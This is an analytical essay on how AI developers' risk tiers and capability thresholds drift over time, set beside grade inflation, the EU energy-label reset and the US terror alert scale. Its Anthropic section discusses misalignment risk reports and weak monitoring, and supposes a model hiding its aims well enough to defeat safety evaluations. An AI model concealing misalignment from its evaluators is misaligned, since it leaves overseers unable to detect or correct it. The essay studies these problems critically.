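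After the rewrite, a more dangerous class of model can also carry the same safeguards label as a less dangerous one. In March 2025 Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and reaching it would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3. The nearest equivalent today, though not defined identically, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For the industry as a whole, it recommends security close to SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research institute RAND.

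Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May 2026. A model now reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19. The only explanation in the changelog is that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from this whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach, and Zhu found such vague entries to be common. However, an auditor can work out the direction from the marked-up copy that Anthropic publishes.

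### The threshold for automated research

AI research is the capability that has given Anthropic the most trouble. If models can do it, every other danger may arrive sooner. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The upper threshold was the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress.

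On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing the risks from the model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic did much of this work anyway when it published a sabotage risk report on the model, so it is unlikely to have withheld the label only to avoid the work.

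Two weeks later, AI R&D-4 was gone. It is missing from the current policy, and none of the updates since the rewrite of 24 February mention dropping it, so the rewrite must have removed it. Neither the changelog entry for the rewrite nor the announcement it links to mentions the removal. The remaining threshold is much higher. It is reached only if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. A model that could do everything a junior researcher does, but no more, would have crossed AI R&D-4 but would fall well short of the remaining threshold.

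This change is the clearest case of Anthropic moving a standard, because it made a serious finding harder to reach and Anthropic did not point that out. Its practical effect was smaller than it looks, because Anthropic now has to analyse the risk of misalignment in every Risk Report, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. But the change removed the public signal that models had reached the level of a junior researcher. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

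Anthropic then redefined the upper threshold twice. The February version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling the rate of progress, and others doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April Anthropic settled on the first reading, which is harder to satisfy. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined 9-fold improvement. Two such years bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so one year at double the pace must also bring an 81-fold improvement.

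If AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms but doesn't affect the supply of chips, efficiency improves by 3 × 3, or 9 times, and the combined improvement is 27 times, which is only one and a half times the usual pace. To reach 81 without extra chips, algorithms would have to improve 27 times in a year, three times their usual pace. Anyone who expected the threshold to trigger when researchers became twice as productive should have revised that expectation considerably. Anthropic described this change on its website as one of "two minor updates", but acknowledged in the changelog that it involved "some substantive changes".

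The July version, 3.4, settled another ambiguity. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, but AI tools doubled it, so the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and a steady pace gives no reason to expect that. The argument is reasonable, but this change too excluded a way of crossing the threshold, and it took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the next Risk Report.

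### A result just under two

In the public version of that report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

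An auditor checking whether labels cluster just below the point where burdens begin would look for cases like an estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. One case doesn't establish a pattern, and a quantity that is rising fast has to pass through 1.97 at some point. It is more telling that Anthropic put its doubt in the private version and left a firm "not yet" in the public one.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On the same day, METR published a separate study of Anthropic's pace of progress. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that abilities were improving at about twice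 the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The study's baseline differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, so the estimate does not settle whether the threshold had been met.

Outsiders can't check much of the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

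Anthropic changed its position within days. In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about the direction of the company's research.

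The two statements have different consequences, though. Under the policy, Anthropic must get a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. If the company has met the threshold but no model has, on a literal reading no model is "highly capable" and the requirement does not apply. Anthropic may well commission a review anyway, as it has before. Someone who reads in a share prospectus that the threshold "is met" would probably assume the review was required.

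Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay with a section on the company's "voluntary actions". This fits the policy, which has stated since April that Anthropic remains free to pause even when nothing obliges it to. Anthropic's most restrictive recent step therefore seems to have come from its own discretion and not from a label. When Anthropic last updated the policy's page, on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

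### The words for risk since 2025

Anthropic began giving overall verdicts in words in October 2025, as practice for future obligations.

| Published | Main models | Danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by the model | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 (two reports) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage or misalignment | "Very low" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research | "Very low" |
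| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Misalignment | "Low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Automated research | "Low" |

Anthropic's words for risk have stayed the same or become more severe. The rating for automated research most likely rose. One source, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that it stayed at "low", with less conviction than before, but METR reviewed the February report in detail and gave the report's conclusion as "very low".

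The danger being rated stayed nearly the same when its name changed from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The current policy still describes the threat much as Bowman and colleagues did, as sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The new name sounds milder, and a panel of readers who didn't know the dates would probably rank it so. The coverage did widen, from models that Anthropic had released to some that it uses only internally, which could account for part of the rise.

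The August rating for misalignment is the best evidence of candour in the series. Anthropic wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", but chose the higher rating of "low", just as OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent the higher risk label when in doubt. In the same report, Anthropic made admissions that, as far as anyone can tell, no reviewer had forced it to make. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several, including a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

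Yet the policy requires nothing more of Anthropic at "low" than at "very low". Extra duties, such as explicit approval by the board, begin only if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends its own models as a small addition to it. The rise may also be too small. Mythos 5 succeeded at some software tasks that no public model tested by METR had managed before, and a one-step change can't show whether the risk had doubled or grown tenfold. All five verdicts so far fall on the two lowest levels of whatever scale Anthropic has in mind, so the series is compressed, though five verdicts are far too few to calculate a meaningful entropy.

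It is also hard to say what would prove one of these verdicts wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's August report is more structured than most, but it still shows the difficulty. Its misalignment verdict rests on eight claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their behavior. None of the four supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

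Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at even odds of hidden misalignment, and that an "unlikely" argument alone would lower the chance to 20% and a "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. Four independent arguments, two of each kind, would lower it to 1.8%, which can fairly be called "very unlikely". If all four rest on the same evidence, the chance stays at about 20%. The real case must lie between these two. The arguments use different evidence, but each depends to some extent on Anthropic being able to recognise misalignment, and a model that hid its aims well enough would defeat them all.

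### What outside reviewers made of "low"

METR has reviewed these verdicts since the first one, and its reviews have led to changes in some of the documents. For example, Anthropic prepared a revised version of its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 after METR reviewed it (METR, 2026). However, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's risk label without accepting its argument for that label.

The review of the February verdict on automated research is the starkest example. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and the questions coarse, that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such surveys, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of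 evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. So the label was probably right, but Anthropic had issued it on evidence that did not support it, and checking labels only against outcomes would miss this problem.

In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues reached a similar judgement on the August verdict about misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the private version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.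 They described their review, which was not a second set of tests, as relatively lightweight.

Their reason matters more for readers than their agreement, because a "low" that depends on what models can't do goes out of date as the models improve and must be justified again with each release. It is also hard to establish what models can't do. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the tests did not show an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

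For chemical and biological weapons, calling the risk "low" depends instead on the safeguards, because Anthropic had already conceded that it could no longer argue strongly from its models' lack of biological knowledge. The most important safeguards are the classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the result as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's rating for known chemical and biological weapons. ASL-3 had been in force for fourteen months by the report's cut-off date, so the gap presumably covered most of that time. Anthropic believed the safeguards were working, so it was not inflating the label, but customers who relied on the name "ASL-3" had less protection than they thought.

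## Labels at Google DeepMind and other developers, and whether they can be compared

OpenAI has rated models High and Critical, and Anthropic has applied ASL-3 protections since May 2025. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company had not found a model at one of its own critical levels by July 2026. Google's Gemini models may have been less dangerous than their rivals, or its levels may be harder to reach.

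### Critical levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, is based on "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Like OpenAI's current tiers, these levels describe capability, not the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

Each critical level has an alert threshold below it, meant to warn Google that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2024 the margin was definite, since the alert had to come before a model was within three months of fine-tuning, or a sixfold increase in effective computing power, of the critical level. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert means that a model may reach the level "in the foreseeable future". Google may also move the alert threshold if a model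 triggers the alert while still far from the critical level. Moving a threshold that triggers too early is sensible, but it changes what "below the alert threshold" means, so an auditor needs the date of every change.

Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels" for abilities that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed its lower tiers a year earlier.

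### How the definitions changed

The table summarizes the main critical levels in each version. Version 2.0 (2025) appeared in February 2025 and version 3.0 (2025) that September.

| Version | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Helps a non-expert develop known biological threats | Lets an amateur carry out severe attacks | Speeds up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
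| 2.0 | Substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Makes AI progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |

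The most important change is from ability to expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try. As an invented example, suppose one group a year attempts an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises its chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. That triples the group's ability but adds only 20 expected deaths a year. A rater using version 2.0 might well call this a substantial increase, but one using version 3.0 would need to know whether 20 expected deaths count as "severe scale", and the framework gives no figure.

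Other changes made the levels easier to reach. The weapons level now covers medium-resourced actors too. The cyber level now compares a model with a world without generative AI, whereas version 2.0 compared it with the AI tools of 2024. Nobody can convert old results into new ones from the text alone, because some changes made the levels harder to reach and others made them easier, by unknown amounts.

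Version 2.0 dropped version 1.0's separate level for helping experts develop *novel* biological threats. It also removed the level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves, with an explanation in a footnote. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Readers can tell from this that the standard changed, but not whether it became stricter or looser, much like the vague changelog entries that Zhu found at other developers.

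### What the Gemini reports found

| Model | Date of document | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Below alert | Alert reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert reached, critical level undecided | Alert reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below alert | Alert reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Below alert | Alert reached |

Google's clearest change of standard is in the weapons column. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) said that the model "provides uplift in some stages of some harm journeys" and that the company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. Seven weeks later, the company changed the definition of that level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) then said that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, and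 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the lower alert threshold under the new framework. The report called the new framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a milder label than it had given Deep Think, even though Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology, and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

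Google can argue that such tests are a poor guide to real danger. It also relied on experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro, and on early results from a randomized trial in which novices did laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new label may therefore be more accurate. Google also disclosed the change of definition next to the result and kept its safeguards in place. But it did not rate Gemini 3 Pro under the old definition, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from the new wording and how much from better evidence.

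Google's descriptions then became more severe while the label stayed the same. Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable information" about weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the information as "highly accurate and actionable", though still not novel or complete enough at critical stages. Both models were below the alert threshold, so someone who reads only the label would miss the change.

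Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro have the same cyber label, since both had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Yet Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's main test of hacking skills, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google has since added 13 harder challenges, none of which Gemini 3 Pro solved from start to finish, so the test can again measure progress.

In AI research, scores on a set of engineering tasks called RE-Bench rose from 0.96 for Deep Think to 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 matches a human reference solution. Google described Gemini 3 Pro as "substantially below" the alert threshold and Gemini 3.1 Pro as "beneath" it. The later model card doesn't give the score that would trigger the alert, so the omission of "substantially" is the only public hint that the gap had narrowed.

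By October 2026 Google was publishing much longer reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both critical and tracked levels. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work. A month later Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for accelerating AI research. Google's models may contribute less to research than Anthropic's, or Google may set a higher bar for calling an acceleration significant. Version 3.0 dropped the example of a doubled rate, which would have helped outsiders tell which explanation is right.

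### Where the record is too short

The final assessment for each of the four models in the table was that it had not reached a critical level. Because that label is the same for every model, only the alert threshold has given readers any information. The uniform result may still be accurate, since a top tier should stay empty until a model belongs there.

There are too few alert results to test for a trend, especially because they fall under two definitions. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026, but most are for smaller or specialised versions, which an auditor should not count as separate cases. The tracked levels have existed only since April 2026, so it is too early to test them for drift.

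The rules are easier to compare over time than the results. In 2024, if a model reached the alert threshold before safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps, such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, its response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention one. But the rule for releases became broader. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case before general release of a model at a critical level, and version 3.0 extended this to all external releases.

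Version 3.1 then added an exception that lets Google skip the capability assessment for a "low-risk external deployment", such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the release would be acceptable even for a model at a critical level. "Low-risk" here describes how few people get the model, but a reader used to looking for the word "low" in risk reports could easily take it to mean that the model itself is low-risk.

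### Other developers' tiers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, among them Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

Meta's 2025 framework rated models Moderate, High or Critical. Meta would not release a High model until safeguards had reduced its risk to Moderate, and it would stop developing a Critical one. The same label therefore had different consequences at different companies. OpenAI sells models that it rates High and Critical, while under Meta's rules every released model should have been Moderate. Microsoft's 2025 framework has four levels, from Low to Critical, and requires further review and safeguards before a model in the top two is released. Amazon set a single critical threshold for each danger and judged in 2025 that its Nova Premier model was safe to release. By the end of 2025, none of Meta, Microsoft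 and Amazon appears to have publicly given a model one of its harsher labels.

xAI, the developer of Grok, measured how its systems behave instead of sorting them into tiers. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives the share of harmful requests that the model carried out in a test of AI agents, which was 8% or 10% depending on the configuration. Such a figure depends on the safeguards as well as the model's abilities, so it can't be converted into "High" or "Critical".

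METR's list contains no Chinese developer. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, found that DeepSeek had reported no tests of its R1 model for biological or chemical dangers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published a scale in July 2025 with a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. It tested models from several companies against the scale and found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

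### One danger, several labels

Help with biological weapons is the best risk to use for comparing companies because nearly all of them cover it. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and one way it can reach Critical is by enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. Google's critical level depends on the expected harm and the actor's resources. The table applies these definitions to three hypothetical models.

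| What the model can do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make a known weapon, greatly increasing expected deaths | High | Threshold for known weapons | Critical level |
| Give the same help, but so few people would attempt an attack that expected deaths barely rise | High | Threshold for known weapons | Tracked level or no label |
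| Help only experts in well-funded programs to create a new pathogen | Critical | Threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace a world-leading specialist | Probably no label |

The last row shows that a model could be Critical at OpenAI without reaching any of Google's levels for weapons, because those levels cover only low- to medium-resourced actors. Such a model would probably have reached Google's 2024 level for experts. To meet Amazon's 2025 threshold, a model had to enable a non-expert to produce and use a weapon reliably, so a model that helped with only some of the steps might be High at OpenAI and have no label at Amazon.

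The companies also treat doubt differently. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. Google could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached its critical level, so it added safeguards but recorded the result as "more evaluation needed". In the summer of 2025, all three companies were unsure about much the same danger and took precautions. Someone comparing only the labels would have thought that two had found a serious danger and one had not.

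Differences in testing also make the labels harder to compare. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models soon reach the top scores on such tests, and it is unclear what a high score means for real attacks. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven companies that had reported a controlled trial with people by July 2025. In that trial, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Two companies could adopt the same definition and still test for it differently, one with a controlled trial and the other with automatically graded questions.

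### What independent scores measure

Outside groups have graded the companies, but mostly on how well they manage risk. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, with scores ranging from 8% to 35%. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta and xAI a D, and DeepSeek and Zhipu an F.

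Reviews of a single framework can show more about how its labels are changing. One such review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the 2026 update an improvement, particularly because of the tracked levels and stricter security, but criticised the thin section on governance and the continued reliance on Google's own judgement.

These grades help a reader decide how far to trust a company's process, but not whether OpenAI's "High" is equivalent to Google's alert threshold. A company with an excellent framework could still use risk levels that outsiders can't match to another company's.

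### No model with five ratings

If four of five brokers rate a stock "hold" and the fifth rates it "buy", the fifth rating stands out. An investor can check whether that broker is usually more favorable than the consensus, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar did, and so identify at least the brokers whose ratings are most inflated.

AI developers each rate their own models. If four developers call their models "moderate" and a fifth calls its model "low", the fifth may have the safest model or the most lenient standard. More labels of this kind won't show which is true, because each new label applies to a different model.

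Gemini 3 Pro is a rare exception. Outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate" on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Google considered this rating consistent with its own tests, which had led to the label "CCL not reached". Both labels may be right, but "not reached" covers everything from a harmless model to one just short of the critical capability level (CCL), so it can't be used to confirm or contradict "moderate".

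The frameworks sometimes require comparisons between companies. When Google decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it may consider whether a competitor's model has reached the same level with weaker protection, which means judging that model on Google's own scale. If Google published these judgements, they would be the closest thing to a second opinion on the model's level, but the framework doesn't require it to.

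## Remedies tried on other inflated scales

The European Union, several universities and the American intelligence agencies have tried to repair scales whose labels had stopped being useful. Their remedies were to reset the scale, publish the typical grade, limit how often raters could give the top grade, or define words as ranges of numbers. Most had side effects, and one probably added to the inflation.

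### Starting the scale again

Since 1995 European shops have had to show an energy label on household appliances. The scale originally ran from a green A for the most efficient to a red G. As appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ instead of making an A harder to earn. From 2014 it banned the sale of refrigerators rated below A+, so the least efficient refrigerator in a shop had a green A+ label.

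Refrigerator grades rose because the refrigerators had improved since 1995, not because anyone had secretly changed the standard. But shoppers needed to know which models on sale were the worst, and "A+" sounded like a top grade even on those.

In March 2021 the EU went back to a scale of A to G for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and screens. It left class A empty at first to make room for better products. A refrigerator rated A+++ could become a B, C or D, because the EU had also changed the formula for the ratings. The 2017 regulation behind the reset provides for further resets and calls for a review once 30% of the products sold in a group reach class A or half reach A or B.

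In *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences* (2021), Faure, Guetlein and Schleich tested the new scale before shops used it. In 2018 they asked 1,099 people in Germany to imagine that their refrigerator had broken down and to choose between two replacements at a time. The refrigerators differed in size, price, warranty, customer rating and energy class. One group saw the old classes (A+, A++ and A+++), another saw new ones (G, E and B), and a third saw both.

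| Label shown | Extra amount people would pay for the best class over the worst | Predicted share choosing the best class |
|---|---|---|
| Old | €331 | 37% |
| New | €564 | 53% |
| Both | €331 | 37% |

The new label made people value the best refrigerators much more, but showing the old label next to it removed the whole benefit. Faure and colleagues suggest that people may have dismissed the two labels as inconsistent. An auditor still needs both ratings to convert old labels into new ones, so anyone who redesigns a scale may do better to publish the conversion separately from the label that buyers see.

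The purchases were hypothetical, although the results were similar among people who planned to replace their refrigerator within three years. The gap between best and worst also grew from two classes to five, and the worst refrigerators went from green to red, so it is unclear how much the letters themselves mattered. The extra €564 isn't evidence of better understanding either, because the study did not compare it with the value of the electricity saved. In research for the UK government, shoppers were only moderately confident that they understood energy labels, and found it hard to work out what a label meant for their finances.

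The EU could reclassify every refrigerator by measuring how much electricity it used. No comparable measurement exists for the danger of an AI model, so a developer that resets its tiers has to make new judgements, and these may drift too.

### A terror alert that stayed in the middle

The United States abandoned a compressed scale, the colour-coded terror alert it had introduced in March 2002. The alert had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level started at yellow, never fell to green or blue over the next nine years, and rose to orange five times, for about three months in total. The government used red only once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain. The entropy of the national level was therefore about 0.2 bits, out of a possible 2.3 for five levels.

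This compression favored the label least likely to bring blame on officials, not the most flattering one. An official who lowered the alert to green would have faced serious blame if an attack followed, but risked little by leaving it at yellow. Staff who rate AI models may face a similar choice when "moderate" is the label that nobody will criticize.

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and impending. Each alert would describe the threat and expire on a stated date unless the department renewed it. Normally there would be no alert, so officials would have to justify issuing one rather than removing one.

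However, the department issued no alerts of either kind for more than four years, so the new scale was stuck, as the old one had been at yellow. In December 2015 the department added a milder notice, the "bulletin", for general threats that did not meet the standard for an alert.

### Publishing the usual grade

In 1996 Cornell University's faculty senate voted to publish each course's median grade online and on students' transcripts, to make grades easier to interpret. The senate reasoned that a B− in a course with a median of C+ is often a better performance than a B+ in a course with a median of A. With the medians on transcripts, employers could see this, and students might be more willing to take courses with strict grading.

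Bar and Zussman (2005) found in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* that the opposite happened, and they explain it with a simple model. One course has a median grade of 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another has a median of 0.625. If students don't know the medians and choose by interest alone, half take each course and the average grade is 0.75. Once they all know, 65% choose the lenient course and the average rises to 0.79, although neither teacher has changed their grading standards.

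The data covered more than 800,000 grades from 1990 to 2004. Before students could look up the medians, a course's past median had no detectable effect on enrolment. Afterwards, enrolment was 18% higher for each additional grade point in the past median, such as the difference between a B and an A. This result applied to courses above the introductory level that ran once a year and had at least ten students. The effect was too small to detect when the researchers added small courses and those offered every semester, many of which were compulsory. Students with the highest admission test scores were less attracted to lenient courses.

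Cornell's grades were rising anyway, with the share of A's going from 36% in 1990 to 49% in 2004. *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) attributed "a significant share" of the later acceleration in grades to students' choice of courses. The working paper's simulation suggests a smaller role, since it put the effect at about 0.02 grade points, while the average grade rose by almost 0.08 between 2000 and 2004 alone.

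The damage to rankings may have been worse. Bar and Zussman ranked economics graduates by their ordinary grade average, then again after adjusting each grade for the course's average. An index of the mismatch between the two rankings was more than three times as high for students who could see course medians throughout their studies as for those who never could. Some students had apparently overtaken others by choosing lenient courses.

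But Cornell had carried out only half of its plan. *Students Question Median Grades* (Masci) reports that the medians went online in 1998 but did not appear on transcripts until 2008. For ten years, students could use them to find easy courses, while employers could not use them to discount the grades. In 2011 Cornell took the medians off its website and kept them on transcripts, which was closer to the original aim. The research on enrolment covers only the earlier period. The blog NeuroDojo (2024) reports that Cornell has since stopped printing them on transcripts too.

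Graders also react to published norms. *Information and Inflation* examined grading at Occidental College after instructors began to receive the average grades across campus. Grades in courses that had been stricter than average rose by 0.08 points more than grades in other courses, which narrowed the gap between strict and lenient graders. The strict instructors may have felt that they were being unfair to their students.

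If someone published how often each outside reviewer rates AI models "low" risk, readers could discount the lenient reviewers' labels, but developers could also use the list to choose a lenient reviewer. Strict reviewers might then become more lenient to avoid losing work. Publishing the distribution of stockbrokers' ratings did not have this side effect, perhaps partly because the brokers' customers could not shop for a better rating of themselves.

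### Capping the top grade

A university can also limit the number of high grades directly. Princeton told professors in 2004 that no more than about 35% of grades should be A's. According to an account quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The problems of grade inflation* (2025), Princeton dropped the policy after a 2014 faculty report found, among other things, that the limit made it harder to recruit students, especially athletes. Applicants could choose a university with more generous grades, and Princeton could not make its rivals adopt the same limit.

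Wellesley College's cap is better documented. From autumn 2004, the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was not supposed to exceed 3.33, or B+, unless the professor explained the exception in writing. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares departments that had been above the limit with those already below it. Conversable Economist (2014), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the study, summarizes the results. The gap between the two groups narrowed but did not close. Students became less likely to take courses or major in the departments that had to lower their grades, and gave their teachers there worse evaluations.

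Harvard is about to try a stricter limit. By spring 2025, about two-thirds of its undergraduate letter grades were A's, although the student handbook reserved an A for "extraordinary distinction". In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap the number of A's in a course at 20% of its students plus four, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. The cap takes effect in autumn 2027, and Harvard will reassess it after three years, according to CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded*.

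The extra four places make the cap much looser for small classes. A seminar of 10 can give six A's, or 60%, while a lecture of 150 can give 34, or 23%. Harvard expects about a third of all grades to be A's. There is no limit on A-minuses, so they could become as common as A's used to be. The faculty also voted to award honors according to students' average percentile rank in their courses. These ranks won't appear on transcripts, but they will give Harvard a separate way to compare students even if A-minuses become that common.

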